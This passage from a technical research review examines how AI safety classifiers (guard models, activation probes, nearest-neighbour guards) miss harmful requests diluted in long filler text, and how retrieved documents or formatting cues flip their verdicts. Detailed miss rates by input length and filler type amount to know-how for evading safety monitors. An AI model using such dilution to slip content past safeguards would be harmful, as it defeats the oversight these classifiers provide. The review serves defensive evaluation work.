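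The topic of the filler had a smaller effect. Recall was between 1.7 and 4.5 points higher with filler on a similar topic than with random filler, depending on length. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the model primed for risk. If so, it could also raise scores on safe samples, but they compared the two kinds of filler only on unsafe ones.

### How much is dilution and how much is length

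The control separates the two causes reasonably well. These averages cover the 13 models, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode only:

| Input | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe sample in Wikipedia text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| The unsafe sample repeated to full length | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

If the two effects add up, dilution accounts for about 33 of the 51 points and length for the other 18. The comparison at 256 words shows that dilution had begun before the first measurement. Prompts in the source benchmarks average between 8 and 182 words, so even a 256-word input is often mostly filler.

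The split is only approximate. A text that repeats the same request hundreds of times is unusual and gives a guard many chances to detect the request, so the length effect on a single sample could be larger than 18 points. The guards also missed about a third of the longest control inputs, in which every sentence came from an unsafe sample.

The longest inputs may have exceeded some models' context windows, since 32,768 English words make more than 40,000 tokens by a common rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) gives a 32,000-token window for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B v0.3, the model WildGuard builds on. But WildGuard's recall had already dropped to 13.7% at 4,096 words, which fit easily within that window. The limit can explain some of the final drop in recall for some guards, but little of the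 earlier decline.

### Outputs without a verdict

A guard model generates its verdict as text, so unlike an encoder classifier, it can output something other than a verdict. At 32,768 words, this happened on 39.7% of inputs with WildGuard and 36.0% with NemotronGuard V3. Chen and colleagues counted every unreadable output as a wrong answer, meaning a false alarm if the sample was safe and a miss if it was unsafe.

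Under that rule, WildGuard's FPR rises from 16.3% to 43.1%, but this is almost certainly not severe score inflation. If unreadable outputs were equally common on safe and unsafe samples, subtracting them would leave an FPR of about 3.4% for WildGuard and 9.9% for NemotronGuard V3, compared with 13.7% for NemotronGuard V3 on short inputs. NemotronGuard V2 and gpt-oss-safeguard would also be no higher than they were at 256 words. That assumption could be wrong, and testing it would require separate counts for safe and unsafe samples.

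The distinction may not matter to an operator, though. Software that blocks any input without a readable verdict will block many harmless long documents, just as it would if their scores had risen, while software that lets such inputs through will miss attacks. Which error length causes therefore depends on code outside the model, so an evaluation should report unreadable outputs separately from false positives and missed attacks.

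Repetitive structure, as well as length, can evidently make a guard model's outputs unreadable. On a collection of prompts packed with example dialogues, 88.1% of YuFeng-XGuard's outputs were unreadable because the model followed the pattern of the examples. On the longest Wikipedia inputs, 0.2% were unreadable. This is a reason for caution about templates and logs, which are also repetitive.

### From attention to verdict

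Chen and colleagues then looked inside six of the guards to find where the harmful evidence gets lost. They measured how much attention went from the last token before the guard's answer to each of the unsafe sample, the filler and the surrounding template, averaged over all heads and layers. They used that token because the verdict depends on the information it holds from the rest of the input.

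As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of attention going to the unsafe sample fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard, while the share going to filler rose. This drop was far smaller than evenly spread attention would have produced, since the input became 128 times as long. In the control, which had no filler, attention to the unsafe text was higher at the longest length than at the shortest.

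The next link is the guard's preference between its two possible answers. A language model gives every candidate for its next token a number, also called a logit though distinct from the attention logits of the previous section. Chen and colleagues defined

margin = ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe)

where ℓ is the logit of each answer. A positive margin produces the verdict "unsafe". On padded inputs the average margin shrank in all six guards, and in several the distribution moved partly below zero. In the control it showed no systematic decline. These six guards must therefore differ from the full group of 13, whose recall did fall in the control.

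Across the six guards and eight lengths, the margin and recall rose and fell with attention to the sample. After controlling for length, attention correlated with the margin at 0.65, and the margin correlated with recall at 0.83. A strong correlation between the margin and recall is almost guaranteed, since the sign of the margin decides the verdict. The correlation between attention and the margin is more informative, but it is based on 48 points from only six models and does not establish that lost attention caused the smaller margin.

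Interventions are better evidence, and Chen and colleagues ran two on unsafe inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words. In one they hid parts of the input from the guard's attention:

| What the guard could attend to | Recall |
|---|---|
| The whole input | 47.8% |
| Only the unsafe sample and the template | 70.2% |
| An equal amount of random filler and the template | 24.0% |

Removing the filler restored most of the lost recall, but shortening the input without keeping the unsafe sample did not. In the last row, where the unsafe sample was hidden, the guards still flagged 24% of the inputs. These inputs were unusual, since they were encyclopedia fragments with everything else masked, so 24% is not an ordinary false-positive rate. Still, some of the 47.8% flagged in the first row may also have been flagged for reasons unrelated to the harmful text.

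The other intervention changed only a few attention heads. Attention to the unsafe sample is concentrated in a small group of heads, with the top 5% accounting for between 28% and 52% of it. Most of these heads already exist in the general model the guard was built from, and fine-tuning strengthens them. At 32,768 words, 9.4% of the attention in Llama Guard 3's top heads still went to the unsafe sample, compared with 1.8% in the top heads of the underlying Llama model.

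Chen and colleagues selected the heads that most consistently favoured the sample over the filler and multiplied their attention to the sample by 2, 4 and 8. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change to an equal number of random heads gave no useful improvement. This is convincing evidence that the selected heads play a causal role, but the role is modest. Hiding the filler recovered 22.5 points, so most of the damage must come through other heads or later layers.

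### Conversation, code and Chinese as filler

Wikipedia text is unusually tidy filler. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the same six guards, using 800 samples and filler from three other sources: real chatbot conversations, source code in many programming languages, and Chinese Wikipedia.

| Filler | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 2,048 words | Recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
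| Code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| Chinese | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% |

Dilution occurred with all three fillers, so it does not depend on English encyclopedia prose. Recall varied with the filler, though, and at 256 words it was 15 percentage points higher for unsafe samples padded with code than for those padded with conversation.

That gap may arise because a harmful English request stands out among lines of code, making it easier to detect. Or code may itself raise scores, in which case guards would also flag more of the safe samples. Chen and colleagues report recall and F1 for these fillers but no separate false-positive rate, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The difference matters for this report because code is the closest of their fillers to machine-written boilerplate. None of the fillers consists of JSON records, server logs or the repeated templates of an agent's tools.

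### Chunking and attention sharpening

Chen and colleagues propose two remedies that need no retraining. The first, chunking, splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole input if any piece is rated "unsafe". In a small piece, the harmful text makes up a large share, just as it did before the padding was added.

The second, attention sharpening, lowers the softmax temperature θ in the selected heads from 1 to between 0.1 and 0.7. Suppose a harmful token's attention logit is 2 higher than a filler token's. The harmful token receives e², or about 7.4, times as much weight as the filler token at θ = 1, and e⁴, or about 55, times as much at θ = 0.5. Unlike the intervention above, sharpening can be applied without knowing where the harmful text is. But it requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on guards that a company offers only as a service.

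No single setting was best at every length, so Chen and colleagues chose settings from a table indexed by length and by whether the text was a prompt or an answer. They also ran the unmodified guard first and kept its verdict if it was "unsafe". These are the averages for six guards on held-out SafetyNIAH samples:

| | No remedy | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all lengths | 64.9% | 82.0% | 76.4% |
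| FPR, all lengths | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Tokens processed, 256 words | 1× | 1.44× | 1.48× |
| Tokens processed, 32,768 words | 1× | 2.94× | 1.76× |

Chunking removed most of the effect of length on F1. Between the shortest and longest inputs, F1 fell from 85.0% to 79.4% with chunking and from 82.7% to 40.2% without it. Sharpening helped less, and its best single setting reached an F1 of 56.2% at 32,768 words.

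Chunking produces false alarms, which accumulate over chunks as the previous section explained. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the FPR rose from 21.8% to 75.5% with 64-word chunks and from 14.2% to 34.9% with 512-word chunks. If errors were independent, the increase for 512-word chunks implies that each added chunk of filler triggered a false alarm about 0.4% of the time. A group of guards had already classified this filler as safe. Ordinary documents have had no such screening, so the false alarm rate in practice is probably higher.

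F1 makes the trade-off look better than it is, because 58% of SafetyNIAH inputs are unsafe. If only 1 input in 1,000 is harmful, an FPR of 29.4% means that fewer than 0.4% of flagged inputs are harmful, even with perfect recall. But the unmodified guards, with an FPR of 16.9%, would be hardly more usable.

Averaged over five test sets, two of them collections of long-input attacks, chunking improved the main score by 21.8 points and sharpening by 12.6. The gains varied widely between guards. Chunking gave the two NemotronGuard models about 40 points each, Qwen3Guard 1.8 and PolyGuard nothing. Part of the NemotronGuard gain probably comes from turning unreadable outputs into readable ones. The false-positive rates support this, since sharpening cut the mean rate from 24.9% to 15.8% on a set of padded answers from reasoning models. Sharpening keeps every "unsafe" verdict and so cannot remove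 a genuine false alarm. The reduction must therefore come from safe inputs that had received no readable verdict the first time.

Zhang and Wan (2026), in *RST-Guarder*, also found that guard models degrade on long answers, and they also score segments separately. But they first run a parser to work out how the segments relate to each other in the text's argument. They then combine the scores with a probabilistic model that uses those relations, rather than flagging the whole text whenever one segment is flagged. They report better detection and significantly fewer false positives. If that result holds up, the false alarms from chunking come mostly from the rule for combining scores. However, the method assumes that the text has a discourse structure, and a list of log entries has very little.

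### Other tests of long inputs

Ghorbanpour and Fraser had found dilution a year earlier, in general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. They gave Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models numbered lists of social media sentences and asked which ones were toxic, offensive or hateful. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added benign ones, up to 200 sentences in all. Recall and precision fell in all three models. Precision would fall in any such design, because each added benign sentence is another chance for a false alarm.

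Their results also agree with the drift toward "safe" in SafetyNIAH. When Llama 3 judged toxic-comment data one sentence at a time, it caught 98% of the toxic sentences but flagged 37% of all sentences, although only 11% were toxic. In long lists, it flagged close to the true share but identified the toxic sentences less accurately. Because the lists were random assortments of unrelated sentences, they share SafetyNIAH's main weakness as a model of real documents.

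Harm in real long texts is often less isolated than in padded ones, but length can still weaken a detector when the harm is spread out. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, found that a nearest-neighbour guard's AUROC fell from 0.742 to 0.554 on naturally long prompts, even though harmful content ran throughout them.

Training on long inputs may help more than either remedy. A large context window alone is not enough, since Llama Guard 3 lost most of its recall at lengths far below its limit. Makers nonetheless advertise window size, and Mistral (2026) lists 128,000 tokens for Mistral Moderation 2. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter guard model that the software company ServiceNow trained on examples of up to 32,000 tokens. The team tested it on 282 documents of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, including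 incident reports with harmful material hidden in a comment thread or a metadata section. The model caught 96% of the unsafe documents at an FPR of 1%, but recall dropped to 78% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

This is encouraging, but the same team wrote the training data and the test, and there were no short versions of the same documents for comparison. Kasundra and colleagues also compared guards on public benchmarks of mostly short texts and on their own simulated agent transcripts, which include tool calls and run to 32,000 tokens. Here the errors went in both directions:

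| Guard model | Recall, public sets | Recall, agent transcripts | FPR, public sets | FPR, agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 89% | 77% | 11% | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 94% | 25% | 18% | 2% |
| IBM Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 90% | 28% | 15% | 1% |
| IBM Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 86% | 86% | 13% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67% | 21% | 6% | 32% |

Two guards from the same IBM family failed in opposite ways. The larger one called nearly everything safe, while the smaller one called nearly everything unsafe, so its 86% recall doesn't show that it can recognize unsafe content. Of the 1,773 "safe" transcripts, 746 contain an attack that involves no unsafe content, and flagging one of those is arguably correct. But these transcripts can't explain the smaller guard's false positive rate of 83%. When the task was to detect any attack at all, it flagged 90% of the transcripts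 that contained none.

A vendor's test shows the same split among commercial services. General Analysis' *GA Guard Thinking* reports results on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail flagged every benign input and Lakera Guard flagged 99.9% of them, while Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety flagged 0.1% and missed nearly all the harmful ones. A rule that flags a document if any chunk is flagged would produce rates near 100% at such lengths, but the benign texts could also be responsible. General Analysis' own guard, which competes with these services, performed best in the test.

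Llama Guard 4 appears in all three comparisons, and length alone cannot explain its false-positive rates on long inputs. It flagged 1.4% of safe samples embedded in 32,768 words of filtered Wikipedia text, 32% of safe agent transcripts and 52% of the benign inputs in the vendor's long test. Its false-positive rates on short texts in the same three sources were between 6% and 16%. The low rates in SafetyNIAH therefore cannot be assumed for other kinds of long text, but the higher rates don't prove that boilerplate inflates the model's scores, because the long inputs differ in format, subject and labelling as well as length.

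## Experiments on activation probes and embedding classifiers

Padding made most guard models miss harmful text, but it is hard to tell where the evidence is lost because attention, later layers and the written verdict all contribute to a guard model's answer. Activation probes are easier to analyze because researchers can leave the monitored model unchanged and vary only the rule that combines many token scores into one. When Google DeepMind did this with inputs of around 900,000 tokens, one change of rule cut the share of missed attacks from 88% to zero but raised the false-positive rate from zero to 44%.

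### Short training prompts, very long test prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short attack prompts or ordinary short prompts, then tested them on far longer inputs. To make a long benign prompt, they took a real user's coding request, had Gemini name public code repositories with related content, and placed that code before or after the request until the prompt was close to Gemini's limit. These prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. They made long attack prompts in a similar way, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

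This setup resembles the SafetyNIAH test, but its inputs are about twenty times as long and it uses real code as filler. It may be easier in one respect, because no attack sits deep in the middle of the input, where guard models did worst. There seem to be few long attacks. Kramár and colleagues removed attacks that overlapped with the training data, and nearly all the miss rates they report are multiples of 1/231. If 231 attacks remained, a 3.0% miss rate is seven missed attacks and a 1.7% miss rate is four. The benign set has 812 prompts.

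### Five aggregation rules

The table sets the mean and the moving average described earlier beside three other rules, leaving out the final σ.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/*n*) · Σⱼ *w*·*x*ⱼ |
| Exponential moving average | maxⱼ *E*ⱼ, where *E*ⱼ = 0.5·(*w*·*x*ⱼ) + 0.5·*E*ⱼ₋₁ |
| Attention | Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(*q*ₕ·*y*ⱼ)·(*v*ₕ·*y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ₕ·*y*ⱼ) ] |
| Hard maximum | Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ·*y*ⱼ) |
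| Rolling window (one head) | maxₜ [ Σⱼ exp(*q*·*y*ⱼ)·(*v*·*y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*y*ⱼ) ], with *j* running over the ten tokens that end at *t* |

The mean and the moving average use the activations *x*ⱼ directly. In the other designs, a small neural network first converts each token's activations into a shorter list of numbers, *y*ⱼ. The product *v*·*y*ⱼ is then the token's score, and *q*·*y*ⱼ determines its weight. Each pair of *q* and *v* is called a head.

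An attention probe can give a suspicious token more weight than its neighbours, so it should resist dilution better than a plain mean. But it still averages over the whole input. For a 100-token request to receive half the total weight, its tokens' *q*·*y* values must exceed those of the other tokens by about 2.9 in a 2,000-token prompt and about 9.1 in a 900,000-token prompt. Training on short prompts doesn't require a probe to learn so large a gap.

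### Misses and false alarms on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues chose every probe's threshold on short prompts, and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. For most designs they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on held-out short prompts. These are the results on new prompts:

| Classifier | FPR, long | Missed attacks, long | FPR, short | Missed attacks, short |
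|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 13.7% |
| Exponential moving average | 13.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Hard maximum, trained with attention | 44.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| Hard maximum | 7.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 15.3% |
| Hard maximum, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 9.5% |
| Rolling window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 8.6% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
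| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.2% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 11.4% |

The clearest evidence comes from designs that share their training and differ only in how they combine scores afterwards. The moving-average probe, for example, is trained as a mean probe. On short prompts the two made almost the same errors. On long prompts the mean probe was useless, flagging 0.5% of benign prompts and 0.9% of attacks, while the moving-average probe caught nearly every attack but raised many false alarms. Replacing attention with a hard maximum had the same effect. Kramár and colleagues picked the best of 100 runs for each row, so the two probes in a pair may not have identical weights, but that probably doesn't explain why both errors moved in the predicted directions in both pairs.

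The trade-off also appears in inputs shorter than a million tokens. The mean probe had an FPR of 8.2% on benign multi-turn conversations about security, but it missed 63.3% of conversations that escalated into an attack. The moving average missed 5.4% of the attack conversations, with an FPR of 75.4% on the benign ones.

The extreme 82.1% result for the 20-head maximum deserves some caution. A sum of twenty maxima has more ways to rise by chance than a sum of fewer. But probes with a hard maximum varied widely between training runs, so part of the gap between 7.8% and 82.1% could be luck.

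The rolling-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, kept both errors low. Its FPR rose only from 0.7% on short benign prompts to 1.2% on long ones, even though it also takes a maximum, which could let false alarms accumulate over the windows of a long prompt. The repository code must almost never have scored near the threshold, perhaps because the probe's benign training data included ordinary coding requests. It is an open question whether server logs or JSON records would be as harmless.

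Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", which would mean too many false alarms. But in their results, the probe raised no false alarms on 812 long benign prompts and missed 87.9% of long attacks. The quoted passage also recommends the hard maximum because it prevents dilution, a cause of missed attacks. "Overtriggering" is therefore probably a slip, although it could refer to an experiment that the paper leaves out.

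### How much the threshold explains

Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counting 50 times as much as a miss, which led to stricter thresholds:

| Rule | FPR, long | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0% | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| Exponential moving average | 4.2% | 4.8% | 18.1% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
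| Hard maximum, trained with attention | 3.8% | 2.2% | 24.1% |
| Hard maximum, 20 heads | 23.4% | 0.9% | 18.3% |
| Rolling window | 0.4% | 10.0% | 16.7% |

The hard maximum trained with attention improved most. Its false positive rate on long prompts fell from 44.0% to 3.8%, and it still caught almost 98% of long attacks. So its scores separated attacks from benign prompts quite well, and most of its false alarms had come from a threshold that suited short text. The stricter threshold nearly tripled its misses on short prompts. An operator could avoid this by setting separate thresholds for short and long inputs.

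We can't tell how much a different threshold would help the averaging probes. The attention probe had no false alarms on long inputs, so there is room to lower its threshold, but Kramár and colleagues report no AUROC for the long set. The mean probe flagged so few prompts of either kind that we can learn little from its two rates about how well it ranks them.

Thresholds can fail for reasons other than length. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes that detect harmful requests. Their threshold was set on one dataset and did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful.

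### Long training data and larger judges

Training the attention probe on long inputs cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%. An averaging rule can therefore work on long text if the probe learns to give rare tokens enough weight. This training took 22 times the resources of training on short inputs, mainly because the activations of million-token prompts do not fit in the chips' memory and have to be loaded piece by piece.

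The rolling-window probe came close to this result with short training data alone. Kramár and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the best versions, on about 2,500 probe designs. The search produced variants of the maximum, the best of which had a long FPR of 1.7% and missed 4.8% of long attacks. However, the search used some long examples, so it wasn't a pure test of generalization from short text. The differences between the best designs were not statistically significant. On short public classification tasks, where training and test lengths matched, ordinary attention probes did about as well as the variants that take a maximum.

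The prompted Gemini models classified the text itself. Flash and Pro did not miss a larger share of long attacks than of short ones, unlike the guard models that lost most of their recall at a small fraction of this length. The attacks' favourable positions and the models' size and training may have helped. Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three, missed 55.4% of long attacks and 11.4% of short ones, despite its context window of a million tokens.

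### False alarms from a few technical words

Rules that take a maximum also have a weakness that does not depend on extreme length. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied probes for requests about biological and chemical weapons. A biologist's benign question contains many of the same terms as a harmful one, and under a rule that favours the highest scores, a few of those terms can determine the result. Adding benign biology to the training data had not solved the problem.

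Their remedy averages the scores in every window of 16 tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest averages rather than the single highest. A training penalty also discourages isolated spikes in benign text. Together, these changes raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by about 36% in relative terms over a strong earlier probe. The top-eight rule alone produced a smaller gain. On chemical requests with Llama 3.1, it raised a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false-positive rates from 78.9% to 81.0%, with a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points between runs.

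The rule is also less strict than it sounds, because neighbouring runs share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one very high-scoring token can raise all eight of the top averages. Because the number eight is fixed, a longer text still has more chances of producing high averages. He and colleagues acknowledge that performance gets worse in conversations dense with technical terms, particularly long ones. They did not vary length while holding content fixed, so their results support the vocabulary explanation more firmly than any claim about length.

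### Real coding sessions

Kramár and colleagues assembled their long prompts artificially. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* adds a test on 3,217 benign coding sessions between users and AI agents, the longest of which has 1.02 million tokens. The company Reflection AI trained its probes on agent transcripts with a median length of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of 221,200. It set thresholds to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of benign transcripts and counted a session as flagged if any part crossed the threshold.

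All three probes flagged far less than 5% of the sessions: 0.56% for a recurrent probe, which carries a running summary from token to token; 0.65% for a probe that scores each token separately; and 1.62% for an attention probe. The attention probe did worst here, but in Google's test it raised no false alarms on long inputs. The difference may be that Google computed one average over the complete prompt, whereas Reflection AI computed a new average after every token and kept the highest, so an early average over a few tokens could set off an alarm.

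These low rates show that a rule that includes a maximum can handle very long agent transcripts after training on suitable data. But coding sessions are easier to clear than security work, so the rates do not rule out harm from length. Three prompted language models that judged whole sessions flagged at most 0.09% of them, although they used separate thresholds and a different procedure.

In the same work, both probes and prompted models became worse at detecting harmful steps as the amount of preceding text grew. Reflection AI does not attribute the decline to length alone, because only 29 transcripts reached 128,000 preceding tokens and the longer transcripts also differed in content.

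### A nearest-neighbour guard on long prompts

A nearest-neighbour classifier depends heavily on its stored examples and has no trained weights. Ronchetti audited kNNGuard, which stores 50 allowed and 50 forbidden prompts and scores a new prompt in two ways. One uses a language model's hidden states, or activations, for the prompt's last token at nine layers. The other uses an embedding from MiniLM, a small separate model that processes only the first 256 tokens.

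For each layer, kNNGuard rescales the new prompt's hidden state using the mean and spread of the stored examples. It then finds the 13 nearest examples and lets them vote:

score = Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ/*d*ᵢ) / Σᵢ (1/*d*ᵢ)

Here *d*ᵢ is the distance to example *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if that example is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. Closer examples count more, and layers that separate the two groups well get more weight in the final score. The embedding branch uses the same vote, and kNNGuard combines the branches by favouring the one whose score is further from 0.5.

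The fall in AUROC from 0.742 to 0.554 mentioned earlier occurred in the hidden-state branch, on the content-moderation dataset Aegis 2.0. The first figure is for prompts of up to 256 tokens and the second is for prompts of more than 1,000. Both are averages over two language models with about 4 billion parameters each, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. Naturally long prompts are more realistic than padded ones, but the short and long prompts may also differ in subject and format. AUROC doesn't show whether long prompts caused more misses, more false alarms or both.

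Ronchetti names three causes. The stored examples were all short, so the hidden states of long prompts fell in a region with no suitable neighbours. MiniLM cut off everything after 256 tokens. A single final-token vector also had to represent thousands of tokens, which can drown out a local signal. Attention spreading over more tokens may contribute to this loss of signal. According to *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), in the limiting case of perfectly even attention, a fixed passage's share of attention shrinks as 1/*t* with context length *t*.

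MiniLM discarded most of the text in long prompts but still classified them better than the hidden states, which had access to every token (AUROC 0.785 versus 0.554). Harmful content ran throughout these prompts, so embeddings of the first, middle and last 256 tokens separated the classes about equally well, and the first 256 were enough. Truncation also made each long prompt similar in length to the short stored examples. The result would not carry over to an injection near the end of a file.

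### Length-matched examples and window pooling

Ronchetti then tested several changes that need no training. The table shows AUROC on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, averaged over the two models. Each of the last two rows also includes the changes from the row above it.

| Set-up | Hidden states | Embedding | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stored examples | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Half short and half long examples | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
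| Separate set of long examples for longer prompts | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Plus an embedding model that reads the whole prompt | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| Plus window pooling | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

With separate sets, kNNGuard compares prompts of up to 256 tokens with short examples and longer prompts with long examples. Separate sets recovered most of the lost AUROC in the hidden-state branch and did not affect short prompts. A single mixed set also helped on long prompts, but it lowered the combined AUROC on short ones, from 0.746 to 0.700 with Gemma.

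The embedding column suggests that length is only part of the explanation. MiniLM read at most 256 tokens with either set of examples, yet its AUROC rose from 0.785 to 0.894 when the stored examples came from long prompts. Long prompts in Aegis probably also resemble one another in subject or style. If so, matching examples by length also matches them by type of text, and an operator who only padded short examples to the right length might gain less.

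Window pooling reads the hidden state at every 256th token, scores each one, and averages the two highest scores. With this method, the hidden-state branch reached 0.828, above its 0.742 on short prompts. Using only the highest score gave 0.815. Part of the gain may come from several readings being more reliable than one. Dilution by benign text can't explain all of it, because harmful content ran through these prompts from beginning to end.

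Embedding the complete prompt as a single vector lowered the embedding branch's result from 0.894 to 0.847. The best combined result, 0.886, came from keeping the truncated MiniLM and matching the examples. On this dataset, choosing comparable examples mattered more than covering all the text.

Ronchetti also tested the same changes on HaluBench, where the task is to decide whether an answer agrees with a source passage, and there pooling hurt performance. It lowered the hidden-state branch's score from 0.607 to 0.562 on long inputs, because the answer comes last and the earlier readings are taken before it appears. A safety classifier faces the same problem when text becomes harmful only in combination with something that comes later.

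### Whether hidden states drift with length

The argument for length-matched examples depends on hidden states drifting as inputs grow, even when the risk stays the same. Ronchetti measured this drift on HaluBench by computing the cosine similarity between the average hidden state of the short stored examples and that of new prompts of the same class.

| Prompt length | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-4-E4B-it |
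|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 tokens | 0.840 | 0.910 |
| 257 to 1,000 tokens | 0.179 | 0.063 |
| More than 1,000 tokens | 0.255 | 0.248 |

The short and longer prompts clearly occupy different regions, but the similarity is lowest at medium length, which a steady drift with length would not produce. HaluBench combines six datasets on subjects from finance to medicine, and the short stored examples all come from one of them, so much of the shift could reflect a change of dataset. Separating the effect of length from that of dataset would require padding the same prompts to several lengths and measuring them again.

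Hidden states contain information about position. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), linear probes could estimate how far a model had got through its reasoning, though they did much worse on traces longer than those in training. A safety probe can also pick up positional information if that information happens to predict the label.

Ronchetti credits the discovery of drift to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026). That paper instead shows that an injection probe can get an excellent test score by tracking where it is in the conversation and how much text has just arrived, which is arguably more worrying than drift. It does not measure how hidden states move with length.

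### Probes that learn position and length

The usual test of an injection probe uses transcripts of attacked agents. The positive examples are the moments just after the agent has read an injection, and the negative examples are other moments in the same transcripts. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers from such transcripts, four for the position in the conversation and three for the lengths of the prompt and tool outputs, without using any text or activations. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the model and the application, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for real probes. Position alone gave 0.80 to 0.86. Adding the lengths raised the score to the full classifier's level because an injection makes a tool output longer.

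To find out what real probes respond to, they built matched cases in AgentDojo, a simulation in which agents handle banking, email, travel and chat. A clean twin is the same point in the same task without the injection. A harmless look-alike keeps the attack's formatting, including a block of markup addressed to the agent and signed with the user's name, but contains only a notice, such as a changed meeting time. The table shows the share of cases each probe flagged at a threshold of 0.5, taking the median across six language models. These cases come from applications the probes had seen in training.

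| Test case | Usual training | With matched benign examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |
| Attack in plain text, without the formatting | 98% | 96% |

The usual probe flagged 80% of clean twins but only about 30% of benign tool outputs in general, so something about the points at which attacks tend to arrive raised its scores even when no attack was present. The attacker's template also inflated scores, since look-alikes, which are harmless notices in the same format, were flagged almost every time. The usual probe also picked up part of the injection, since it ranked real attacks above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.87.

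The probes in the right-hand column had clean twins and look-alikes among their benign training examples, and they also used a different fitting method. That method alone lowered the false-alarm rate on clean twins only to 59%, so most of the improvement came from the data. Benign data helps most when it matches the attacks in everything except the attack itself. In a separate comparison, adding clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of benign moments from other positions cut them only to 45%.

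In applications they had not seen, the retrained probes kept false alarms on twins and look-alikes low, at 6% and 10%, but caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the usual probes. A stricter threshold also removed much of the difference between the two. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of a new application's own benign tool outputs, the usual probes caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent and the retrained ones caught 74%. AgentDojo places its injections at predictable points, so position and length may be weaker or different cues in real transcripts.

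## Experiments that change wording or surroundings but not meaning

Kale and Vishwanath's probes flagged harmless notices that resembled attacks only in their formatting. Other classifiers also react to wording and surroundings. Researchers have measured this by changing the words in or around a text without changing its risk. Reassuring text mostly caused misses, while words and phrasing typical of attacks caused false alarms. Some classifiers' scores changed a lot and others' hardly changed at all. Nearly all of these tests use short English prose, so they are only indirect evidence about how classifiers treat JSON records and logs.

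### Benign documents around a question

Many applications search a document collection and paste the results into the prompt before a language model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the pasted text changes a guard's verdict. The team took 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and added to each the five most relevant passages from English Wikipedia, each at least 1,000 characters long. Five guards judged every query with and without the passages: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's general models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which the team prompted to act as guards.

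The verdict flipped in 10.9% of cases on average, from 3% for the most stable guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. Every query was harmful, so a flip to "safe" was a new miss. On average, 72% of flips were new misses and the rest corrected earlier ones, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 accounts for about half of that rise because it flipped often and about nine in ten of its flips were new misses.

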